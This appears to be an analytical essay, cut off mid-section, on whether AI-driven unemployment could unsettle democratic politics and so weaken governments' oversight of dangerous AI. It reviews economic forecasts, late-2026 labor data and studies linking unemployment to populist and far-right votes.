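# AI-driven unemployment and the political conditions for governing AI safely

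## The argument step by step, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of paid work, and some researchers expect it to put many people out of work in a short time. Other researchers ask how governments could keep the most capable AI systems from causing disasters, such as attacks with engineered diseases or a loss of human control over the systems. According to one argument that connects these subjects, mass unemployment would disrupt democratic politics, and governments in turmoil could not supervise dangerous AI. If so, job losses would cause economic harm and also make the other risks from AI harder to manage.

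Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI causes a large and fast rise in unemployment.
2. Unemployment by itself raises votes for extremist parties, or unrest.
3. Those changes weaken democratic government.
4. Weakened governments lose the capacity to oversee AI.
5. This happens while AI is dangerous enough for the loss to matter.

Each premise could be true while the next is false. For example, a country could lose a tenth of its jobs and keep electing the same parties. An extremist party could double its seats and stay in opposition. A government could go through repeated crises while its AI testing agency kept working. The argument therefore needs evidence at five separate points.

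### What the premises mean

The rise in premise 1 is an unemployment shock, a large and fast increase in the share of people who want work and cannot find it. Technological unemployment is unemployment that arises because machines do the work, and it can happen while the economy's output grows. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on that possibility, predicts that voters will be furious at being excluded from a boom, whereas voters in an ordinary recession worry about a shrinking economy. This difference matters for the evidence because output also fell in most past episodes of mass unemployment.

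Extremist parties, in premise 2, are parties of the far right or far left that reject central parts of the democratic order. A populist party presents politics as a conflict between a pure people and a corrupt elite. It is not necessarily extremist, because it can still accept the courts and election results. The radical right consists of nativist and authoritarian parties that compete in elections. Nativists want the state to favor the native-born over immigrants. Researchers classify parties differently, so a finding about "extremist" votes depends on which parties the study counts as extremist. Unrest means demonstrations, general strikes, riots and political violence, which researchers measure by counting events.

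The words "by itself" matter in premise 2 because unemployment seldom rises alone. It often comes with a financial crisis, in which banks fail or stop lending, or with austerity, meaning spending cuts or tax rises to reduce a deficit. It may also come with an inflation surprise, the amount by which inflation exceeds forecasts. If these other troubles, rather than unemployment, drive voters to the extremes, then layoffs caused by AI in a country with sound banks and steady prices might do far less political damage than the history of depressions suggests.

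Democratic breakdown is the end of competitive elections, whether through a coup or the actions of an elected government. Democratic backsliding is a less severe decline in which an elected government weakens the courts, the elections or the press, but elections continue.

AI oversight in premise 4 means the testing, auditing, licensing, incident reporting and international agreements meant to keep advanced AI safe. It depends on institutional capacity, which is a state's ability to make rules and carry them out through staff, money, legal authority and continuity. A regulator has little institutional capacity if it has a strong statute but no engineers, or if its engineers leave at every change of government.

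Premise 5 is about timing. If the turmoil passes before AI systems can do catastrophic harm, the argument fails even if the other four premises are true.

### Who argues for which part

Few people defend the whole sequence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public arguments about AI risk into steps, found five speakers who argued that AI would disrupt jobs faster than institutions could adapt. Only one speaker's argument went from automation to revolution and authoritarian control, and it ended there without mentioning AI oversight.

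Premise 1 is unsettled. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares current models of which occupations AI threatens and finds that their forecasts differ widely.

The economist Anton Korinek and Stephanie Bell, a researcher at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, address the middle steps of the argument. In *AI's Economic Peril*, Bell and Korinek (2023) argue that AI may worsen inequality by changing the labor market, and that inequality and democratic decline reinforce each other. According to their summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024), high inequality brings more elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent, and a weakened democracy is then less able to pass policies that would reduce inequality. A sudden displacement of workers by AI could speed up this cycle, and a society could settle into much wider income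 gaps, with ordinary citizens having less say.

That supports something close to premises 2 and 3, but the cause is inequality rather than unemployment, and one can rise without the other. For example, AI could halve the pay of every translator in a country without any of them losing their jobs. Bell and Korinek also discuss only the damage to democracy, not what a damaged democracy would do about dangerous AI.

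*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, gives a bleaker account. It explores what it calls a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, in which AI matches people across most mental work. Carvalho argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to democratic states because they wanted to head off riots and strikes and needed healthy, educated workers. Human-level AI would end the need for workers. It would also lower the threat of revolt, through surveillance and through virtual worlds that distract people from politics. Carvalho cites research on China, where local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped suppress it.

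Carvalho's account conflicts with premise 2, in which democracy suffers because the jobless are disruptive. Carvalho argues that it suffers because they no longer have the power to disrupt anything. Perhaps both could happen in turn, with unrest while workers still have some leverage and quiet after they lose it. But evidence that unemployment causes unrest does not support Carvalho's account, and surveillance that suppresses unrest would weaken the five-premise argument.

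Von Knebel's literature review *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different reading of history. Von Knebel doubts that fear of an armed uprising was the main force behind modern democracy, and gives more weight to other reasons rulers had for sharing power. These include mass armies, an educated workforce and falling inequality, which made redistribution less costly to the rich. Large-scale automation would undermine all of them. Like Bell and Korinek, von Knebel does not extend the argument to AI oversight.

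Carvalho supplies part of premise 4 in passing. When people lose their jobs, Carvalho argues, income tax revenue falls while demand for welfare payments jumps. To pay for its basic functions, the government must then strike a deal with the AI companies, which gives them power over what the state finances. A government in that position would supervise those companies poorly. Carvalho doesn't draw this conclusion about safety, and says that losing control of AI is not the essay's subject.

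*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), by the philosopher Adam Bales, comes closest to the full argument. It describes a polycrisis, a set of harms that make one another worse. In one strand, AI raises unemployment and inequality. More people then try to join the elite, to escape relative poverty and to get a share of the elite's power. Many fail, and some of them try to overthrow the elite, with support from a population that inequality has alienated. The conflict brings chronic instability and perhaps coup attempts, which reduce the state's capacity, so society handles every other problem worse, including the harms from AI. Bales takes this mechanism from Peter Turchin's work on political instability and from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.

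So Bales gets from premise 1 to premise 4, but with frustrated would-be elites in place of the extremist voters in the premises above. Bales claims only that this failure is plausible enough to be worth planning for, not that it will happen, and compares the exercise to NASA engineers listing the ways a mission could fail. Bales also focuses on the harmful interactions and mostly leaves out the helpful ones. That is reasonable when mapping a danger, but it means that readers can't use the paper to judge how likely the danger is.

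Premise 4 appears most directly in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues. They write that if the institutions that govern AI are weakened, society loses its ability to coordinate against catastrophic risks. However, they start from the use of AI rather than the loss of jobs, and most of the damage they describe could happen at full employment. For example, they describe how AI could flood public agencies with plausible letters, appeals and complaints that staff must by law process.

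*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also makes the general point that disruption in one domain can weaken the institutions responsible for another. It warns that evidence of a harmful mechanism is not evidence that the mechanism could lead to a permanent catastrophe. This warning applies to the whole literature.

On timing there is less to go on. *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, an essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that if human-level AI disrupts political institutions, they will be unprepared for the progress that follows. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, goes further and treats mass unemployment and human extinction as basically one issue, likely to arrive together. Both are arguments about what very capable AI would bring. Neither shows that a smaller wave of layoffs would coincide with the dangerous period. (A neighboring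 worry, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, needs no unrest at all.)

### Why a chain can be weaker than its links

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true, and that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%. Someone could find every step more likely than not and still have good reason to bet against the conclusion. (A 17% chance of losing control over dangerous AI would of course be alarming.)

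The premises are probably not independent, though, because fast progress in AI would make both a large unemployment shock and dangerous systems more likely. As an extreme, invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance of fast progress, and premises 1 and 5 are both true if it happens and both false if it doesn't. The chance that both are true is then 70%, rather than the 49% that independence would give, and the probability of the whole chain rises from 17% to 24%. The safe way to calculate it is to multiply the probabilities of each premise *given that the earlier ones are true*.

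Dependence can also lower the total. AI that can replace most workers may also be good at surveillance, which would suppress unrest. Bales notes that dramatic AI accidents might prompt careful regulation, and that instability could end in an authoritarian coup that raises state capacity. If such a coup happened, premise 3 would be true in the worst way, and premise 4 might be false.

Multiplying percentages hides a further difficulty. Most of the premises are matters of degree, and each effect has to be big enough to produce the next one. For example, unemployment could rise by 5 points and extremist parties could gain 2 points as a result. If that gain still left the same coalition in office, the later steps in the argument would not follow, even though the link between unemployment and extremist support was real.

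Even if a step in the argument is wrong, AI oversight could still fail in more direct ways. Leicht argues in another essay, *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, that jobs could so dominate debate about AI that safety proposals get little attention, even in a healthy democracy. Carvalho expects governments to put speed ahead of safety because they want growth and fear falling behind China.

### Tools for judging the evidence

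Researchers can't run an experiment that puts half a country out of work, so they have to infer causes from events they did not control. The examples below are invented.

The most common problem is a confounder, a third factor that is linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can make one appear to cause the other. For example, when a town's bank fails, local firms may lose their credit and lay people off, while savers may lose their deposits and vote for an extremist party in anger. Unemployment and extremism rise together, but the bank's failure may have caused both. Von Knebel lists confounding and small samples as limits on what we can prove from the history of democracy.

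Fixed effects control for some confounders. Northtown has 10% unemployment and gives an extremist party 20% of its votes, while Southtown has 4% unemployment and gives the party 5%. Long-standing differences in religion or schooling might explain the gap. With fixed effects, a researcher gives each town its own baseline and tests whether the party gains more where unemployment rises more. A baseline for each year also removes shocks that hit every town equally, such as a national scandal. Fixed effects don't control for anything that changes in one town at the same time as unemployment, like the bank failure.

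To estimate how unemployment affects voting, researchers look for an instrumental variable, which is a source of variation in the cause that affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose foreign demand for glass collapses. Towns that took up glassmaking a century ago lose jobs and other towns don't, for reasons unrelated to their current politics. If unemployment rises 4 percentage points more in the glass towns, and the extremist vote rises 2 points more, the estimate is that each point of unemployment adds half a point to the extremist vote. This estimate is valid only if the collapse in demand affected votes through unemployment alone. If the glass firms also stopped paying local taxes and the towns closed their clinics, some of the 2-point rise is due to the closures.

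Studies of towns and regions usually measure a local effect, which is the effect of an area's unemployment on everyone who lives there. This differs from the effect of losing one's own job. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 voters lose their jobs and the extremist party gains 50 votes. Those votes might come from the people who lost their jobs or from neighbors who still have work but fear they will be next, and the town's totals are not enough to tell which.

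Many results are in standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average. If half of a country's districts have 6% unemployment and half have 10%, the average is 8% and the standard deviation is 2 points. In a country split evenly between 2% and 14%, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 6 points. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment is therefore three times as large in the second country.

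Publication bias arises when journals prefer striking results. Suppose twenty teams look for a link that does not exist. The usual statistical test gives a false alarm about one time in twenty, so on average one team will find a link by chance. If a journal prints that team's paper and the other nineteen teams give up on theirs, readers will see only the study that found a link.

Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse. If a party has 10% of the vote and its share rises by 30%, it ends up with 13%. If its share rises by 30 percentage points, it ends up with 40%, which in many parliaments is enough to lead a government.

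## What kind of unemployment AI would cause

Premise 1 requires a large and fast rise in unemployment, but AI could hurt workers in ways that barely change the unemployment rate. Firms could stop hiring instead of laying off staff, or pay less for work that AI has made easier. People could also stay employed but lose occupational status, as when an accountant ends up checking accounts that a machine drew up.

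The unemployment rate is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one, as a share of everyone who is working or looking. In an invented town with 960 people in work and 40 looking, the rate is 4%. If the local insurer lays off 60 clerks and they all look for work, the rate jumps to 10% within weeks. If 60 clerks instead retire over a year and the insurer doesn't replace them, just as many jobs disappear. But if the young people who would have filled those jobs stay at university or give up looking, the rate ends the year at only 4.3%. Pay cuts and lost status don't change the rate.

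The political effects of layoffs and reduced hiring may also differ. A laid-off clerk can blame a former employer and organize with former colleagues, while a graduate whose applications go unanswered may never learn whether AI contributed. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat every kind of loss as unemployment.

### The labor market in late 2026

The United States has not had an unemployment shock. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), but only because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought less. AI is not necessarily the cause of any of this. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in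 November* (2026) links the hiring slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

Layoffs are rare, and companies attribute few of them to AI. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls, and by early November new claims for unemployment benefits were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the number laid off in September. The monthly figures vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May and 1,265 in October.

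These counts could be too low or too high. They include only announced layoffs that a company attributed to AI, so they miss hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. But companies may also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The French Treasury notes that firms sometimes do this, and a labor researcher quoted by Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, calls AI a convenient excuse for chief executives. In June, Goldman modeled the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. But Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few people laid off from work such as copywriting can move into trades such as electrical work.

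The best evidence of harm concerns young people whom firms did not hire. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and divides occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three, a relative fall of about 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 4%.

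In the Stanford data so far, the gap came from less hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose their jobs, and base pay did not explain the adjustment either. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive findings of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, so a slump in graduate hiring for any other reason would look similar. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national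 surveys. Other evidence supports AI as the cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and young workers' employment fared worst in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. Controlling for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI does best at what universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

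Other countries show a similar pattern. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the French central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at about 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But contract terminations also fell, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. The French results therefore show a change in who gets hired rather than a fall in the number of jobs.

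The Canadian findings conflict. Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people now have more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers in those occupations leave or lose jobs about as often as others. The estimated gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, according to the news site The Logic. The researchers cautioned that AI may not be the only cause. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in the youth job market was mainly among teenagers, more than 20% of whom were unemployed by mid-2026. Teenagers seldom hold the office jobs that AI threatens most, so something else must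 be hurting them, and it may be hurting people in their twenties too.

Call centers should be an early test, since chatbots do much the same work. Worldwide call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Of the 70 quarter-ends since 2009 that the company compared with a year earlier, only the last eight showed a fall. This looks like a real turning point, but a loss of about 5% in nearly three years is slow. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes many call centers, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The global total doesn't show whether chatbots caused the decline, and the Philippine industry could still shrink.

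### Forecasts and what has happened since

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Anthropic sells AI that does office work, so mass replacement would mean large sales for the company. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, and Amodei may know more than outsiders about what is coming. Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, has a similar interest. He said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts his prediction with continued growth in the Philippines.

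Amodei's five-year forecast runs to May 2030. A year and a half in, US unemployment is 4.0%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among the youngest workers in exposed jobs fell by 11% over more than three years, far less than the half in Amodei's forecast. Unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points in three and a half years to reach even the low end of the forecast. That would be fast, but unemployment has risen faster in past recessions, and AI systems are improving quickly. The forecast could still come true, though there is little sign of it yet. Amodei has since put more weight on a reason for optimism, the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something as it gets cheaper. If AI does 90% of a job, workers may spend their time on the other 10% and produce far more.

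Goldman's economists expect job losses to be smaller and to come later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%. In August 2025 Briggs and a colleague had put the displaced share at 6% to 7%, also assuming that AI would raise productivity by 15%. The bank's clients invest based on such forecasts, so it has a reason to make them accurate but also a reason to make them interesting.

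Many displaced workers will find other jobs, so displacement does not necessarily mean unemployment. In June, Briggs described the 9% as 15 million people over a decade, or 1.5 million a year if the losses are spread evenly. A government survey counted 7.4 million US workers who lost jobs to closures and cutbacks of all kinds in 2023–2025, about 2.5 million a year. At that pace, AI would add about 60% to yearly job losses of this kind, which would be painful for the people affected but probably not cause an unemployment shock. There would be a shock if most of the 15 million lost their jobs in the same two years.

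Briggs thinks job losses from AI will be concentrated in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady while the economy grew, but it fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. At that rate, such occupations would lose an extra 16% of their jobs in a recession that raised unemployment by four points. However, the evidence comes from only four episodes of recession, and in another of Briggs's tests, a rising jobless rate made the effect of new technology on unemployment only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points larger.

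In their outlook for 2027, published in November 2026, Goldman's economists accordingly expect another year of few hires and few layoffs, with economic growth of 2.4% and no recession, before AI starts to displace more people. They were right about 2026 in one respect, having predicted a year earlier that modest job growth would accompany healthy growth in output. Nobody can test their claim that large job losses will come with the next recession until it happens.

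Others expect gradual adjustment. The McKinsey Global Institute, part of a consulting firm that advises companies on using AI, projects that 6 to 16 million US workers may need to change occupations by 2035. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for skepticism about AI claims, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". Narayanan expects checking and supervision to grow as AI takes over the core of a job. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons besides output, such as having someone to share the blame. Lichtenberg presents these views as an alternative to Goldman's. These views fit the 2026 figures better than Amodei's forecast does, but a delay before a wave of layoffs would also fit those figures better.

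Politics could affect how much unemployment AI causes. Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, whom Cameron cites, contrast a runaway scenario of widespread job loss with one in which regulation and public distrust slow the spread of AI and keep its effects on employment manageable. If voters object early enough, they might prevent the job losses that are supposed to unsettle democracy.

### Why a slump is an imperfect guide

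In a slump, people and firms spend less, so firms sell less and need fewer workers. Once spending recovers, most of the jobs come back. Technological unemployment differs in several ways, most of which make the historical record a worse guide to its political effects.

The most obvious difference from past unemployment is that output may rise. This makes the historical record a worse guide, and it is hard to say whether the effects would be better or worse than the record suggests. A growing economy offers displaced workers more openings and leaves governments more money to help them, though how much more depends on what governments can tax. But voters may also be angrier, as *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts. Canada offers a small example of unemployment rising without a recession. Its youth unemployment rate reached 14.6% in September 2025, whereas earlier spikes came with recessions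 or the pandemic, according to Business Data Lab (2026). The rate had eased to 12.6% by July 2026.

If Goldman's economists are right about timing, however, AI layoffs would come during a recession. Output would be falling when voters reacted, so the historical record would be a better guide. The distinctive period would come after the recession, when output might recover before employment, as it did after the dot-com bust of 2001.

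Banks may also stay sound, since automation raises profits and does not by itself stop borrowers other than displaced workers from repaying their loans. Episodes in which banks failed, such as the 1930s, are therefore a worse guide to AI-driven unemployment, and studies that separate unemployment from financial crisis are more useful. However, AI could cause both through overinvestment. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, according to the Goldman figures in Lichtenberg. If that proved excessive, the construction boom would end, lenders could take losses, and firms might use the downturn to automate.

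Prices may fall if AI makes goods cheaper to produce. A given unemployment benefit would then buy more, and the hardship would be less than past slumps suggest. Prices also fell in the Depression, but that was because people had stopped spending, and the fall made debts harder to repay. The idea that AI will lower prices is still mostly theory. French firms surveyed by their central bank in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years but did not expect a significant fall in their selling prices, as Genre and Parpais report. US prices are rising faster than wages, so evidence on how voters react to inflation may still be relevant.

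When job losses are permanent, the long decline of particular industries is a better guide to their effects than short recessions are. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei studied individual records going back to 1979 and found that workers who lost jobs to technology had slower earnings growth for years afterwards than other displaced workers, and were unemployed again more often. Workers who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 look similar. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Such a loss could shape someone's politics through several elections, whereas many people who lose work in a recession are back at work before the next election.

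Finally, AI may mostly displace educated office workers, and past automation is a worse guide to what would follow. In Mei's data, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as other workers displaced by technology. The political reaction could therefore be milder this time, though AI may also threaten the other office jobs that those graduates could move into. Most research on automation and voting covers manufacturing workers, whose job losses clustered in particular towns. AI job losses are spread out, as Garekar (2026) notes in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, so perhaps no single district will lose enough jobs to change its vote as a factory town might.

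The group that the Stanford study identifies differs even more from the unemployed of past slumps. Many of them were never hired, so studies that compare people before and after a layoff would miss them. Some are more like the frustrated would-be elites in Bales's account of instability than like laid-off steelworkers, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

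## Unemployment and votes for extremist parties

The first half of premise 2 is that unemployment raises votes for extremist parties. Researchers have often tested this, mostly for the radical right, and on average have found a weak link. *Contextual-level unemployment and support for radical-right parties* (Sipma and Lubbers, 2020), a meta-analysis that pooled 162 estimates from 49 studies, found a small positive effect overall. *Economic Insecurity and Populist Radical Right Voting*, Harteveld's review of Sipma's doctoral thesis, gives the correlation as 0.04.

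A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other. The square of 0.04 is 0.0016, so unemployment accounts for about 0.16% of the variation in radical-right support. Unemployment figures are therefore almost no help in predicting where the radical right will do well.

Even 0.04 may be too high, because positive results came mainly from studies that set out a theory of why unemployment helps the radical right. Researchers without such a theory had less reason to hope for a particular answer, and they seldom found an effect, which suggests publication bias. Sipma and Lubbers found the effect in Western and Eastern Europe but not in Northern Europe, and only after 2008, when unemployment coincided with bank failures and austerity.

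An earlier review of 48 articles, *The Radical Right in Western Europe* (Amengay and Stockemer, 2018), similarly found mixed results for unemployment. Researchers had tested more than 20 social and economic conditions as explanations, and only a few, such as crime rates and the number of seats in each electoral district, had a consistent effect.

### How a weak correlation can hide a large effect

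Most elections don't follow an unemployment shock, so these shocks can't explain much of the overall variation in the extremist vote, even if each has a large effect. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 district elections, ten follow a sudden wave of layoffs that adds 10 percentage points to the extremist vote. The vote otherwise varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The correlation between layoffs and the extremist vote would be only 0.04.

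The same correlation also fits a small effect that occurs everywhere. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) reports standard deviations of about 15 points for the far-right vote and 6 points for unemployment across European regions after 2008. If the correlation there were 0.04, each extra point of unemployment would go with about 0.1 points of far-right vote (0.04 × 15 ÷ 6). A five-point rise in unemployment would then add only about half a point to the far-right vote. The average correlation can't show which of these descriptions is right, so the studies that matter most for AI are those that follow voters through a large shock.

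### What the causal studies found

The first meta-analysis limited to causal studies, published in 2024, gives the theory more support. It covers 36 studies of whether economic insecurity increases populism, all of which used an instrumental variable, an experiment or a similar method to separate cause from coincidence. It defines both terms broadly. Insecurity includes import competition, automation, austerity, bank failures and housing shocks as well as labor market trouble. Populism includes the radical left, the radical right and historical fascism.

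All 36 studies reported at least one significant positive effect, meaning one that would rarely appear by chance if insecurity made no difference. Of their 144 estimates, 96 were significantly positive, 41 showed no significant effect and 7 were significantly negative. The evidence was more consistent for right-wing populism (65% of 100 estimates were significantly positive) than for left-wing populism (40% of only 15 estimates).

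Several of the studies found that economic insecurity explains about a third of a recent surge in populism. If a populist party rose from 9% to 18% of the vote, economic insecurity would explain 3 percentage points of that rise. Other factors would have to explain the remaining 6 points and the party's original 9%. The third also includes every kind of economic insecurity that the studies examined, so the part due to unemployment could be much smaller.

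The researchers found signs of publication bias here too. Small, imprecise studies should overestimate and underestimate an effect about equally often, but the imprecise ones in this collection mostly reported larger effects than the precise ones did. The researchers used this pattern to correct the average partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after a study controls for other factors. The correction lowered it from 0.058 to 0.016, a fall of more than 70%, though it was still distinguishable from zero. A partial correlation doesn't convert directly into votes, so the "one third" shouldn't be cut by 70% as well, but the true effect is probably smaller than the typical published one.

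*Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, an essay on this meta-analysis, points out that the results are weakest for the causes people usually have in mind. For labor-market uncertainty, the category closest to unemployment, 24 estimates were positive and 18 were null or negative. The split for import competition was similar, at 28 to 19. Austerity and felt hardship (people's own sense that they are struggling) had more consistent effects. The essay argues that felt hardship may reflect gloomy news and party loyalty more than people's actual circumstances.

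Counting results this way is crude because it treats a study too small to detect a real effect the same as a large study that found none. The 18 null or negative results therefore can't each be taken as showing that job insecurity is harmless. Some categories also contain very few estimates, and the researchers warned against comparing them closely. But a more formal test partly supported the essay. Studies of austerity, felt hardship, bank failures, housing shocks and foreign-currency debt were more likely than studies of import competition to find a significant effect, while studies of labor-market uncertainty were not.

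This casts doubt on the words "by itself" in premise 2, because the strongest results are for troubles that often accompany unemployment. Premise 1 may also be unnecessary. If people's sense of hardship changes how they vote, fear of AI could help populist parties even while the unemployment rate stays at 4%.

### European regions after the 2008 crisis

Algan and colleagues studied one of the largest unemployment shocks in recent European history. Between 2007 and 2013, unemployment rose from 7% to 11% in the European Union and from 9% to 27% in Greece. The researchers matched unemployment to national election results between 2000 and 2017 in about 225 regions of 26 countries, using regional fixed effects to control for stable differences between regions. Most regions of this kind have between 800,000 and 3 million people.

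The study sorted parties into four overlapping groups: far right, such as Greece's Golden Dawn and France's National Front; radical left, such as Spain's Podemos and Greece's Syriza; populist, such as the Dutch Party for Freedom; and hostile to the European Union. A populist party could also be far right or radical left.

For each one-point rise in a region's unemployment, the populist vote rose by 0.9 to 1.1 points, depending on which wider trends the researchers allowed for. The far-right estimate varied more. It was 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they assumed that all of Europe shared the same trends, and a statistically significant 0.44 points when they let southern, northern, eastern and central Europe follow separate trends. The researchers also examined 363 smaller areas in 11 countries, using the share of people in work because unemployment rates were not available.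 In these areas, a one-point fall in employment went with a one-point gain for populist parties and almost no change for the far right.

The evidence that unemployment increases votes is much better for populist parties than for the far right, but premise 2 is about extremist parties. Some of the populist gains went to left-wing parties that accepted democratic rules. For example, Syriza led the Greek government from 2015 and gave up power after losing the 2019 election.

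The change in unemployment mattered, rather than its level. A mining region might have had 12% unemployment for twenty years, while unemployment in a port has just jumped from 4% to 9%. Voters in the port may be angrier, despite its lower unemployment, because they are comparing this year with last year. Voters in the mining region may have adjusted long ago, and many of those who couldn't adjust have moved away. Studies that compare levels and studies that compare changes can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same places, which may be one reason the older literature is so mixed. In the United Kingdom, Algan and colleagues found that the rise in local unemployment between 2007 and 2015 strongly predicted votes to leave the European Union in 2016, but the level in 2015 did not.

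If voters react mainly to rising unemployment, their reaction might fade once it stops climbing, even if the jobs never return. A sudden wave of AI layoffs would then be more dangerous politically than the same losses spread over twenty years. This is only an inference, because Algan and colleagues didn't follow regions through decades of permanently higher unemployment.

To deal with confounders that fixed effects miss, the researchers also used regions' reliance on construction before the 2008 crisis as an instrumental variable for unemployment. Construction had boomed before 2008 and collapsed afterwards, and its share of the regional economy ranged from about 2% to 15%. Regions that had relied on it more saw larger rises in unemployment. With this method, a one-point rise in unemployment added 2.1 to 3.6 points to the populist vote and 0.8 to 1.8 points to the far-right vote, though the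 lower far-right estimates were again not significant.

These estimates are two to four times as large as most of the earlier ones. One possible explanation is that unemployment statistics miss undeclared work and people who have given up looking, and this noise makes ordinary estimates too small. Another is that these estimates may be too large, because a collapse in construction also affects votes in other ways. House prices fall, local banks get into trouble and local governments lose revenue, all of which could anger people who still have jobs. Algan and colleagues checked whether immigration or education could explain the link and found no sign of it, but they acknowledged that a region's dependence on construction was not random.

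A stricter version of the analysis used only the size of the construction sector before the crisis, which later events could not have influenced. Each extra point of construction was associated with a gain of about 1.5 points for populist parties, but with no detectable gain for the far right. This is another reason to trust the result for populist parties more than the one for the far right.

The overall link also depended heavily on the hardest-hit regions. When the researchers removed the quarter of regions with the highest or fastest-rising unemployment, the effect on the combined anti-establishment vote fell from about 1 point to about 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect was strong in southern Europe and weak in the north and center. Perhaps voters tolerate a moderate rise in unemployment and turn against the established parties only when it becomes severe. Algan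 and colleagues cite cross-country work by Matakos and Xefteris that fits this idea. It found that mild recessions helped mainstream parties and deep ones helped their challengers. But the hardest-hit regions were mostly in countries such as Greece and Spain, which also went through severe austerity, so the apparent effect of unemployment may have another cause, such as austerity.

### Whose votes change

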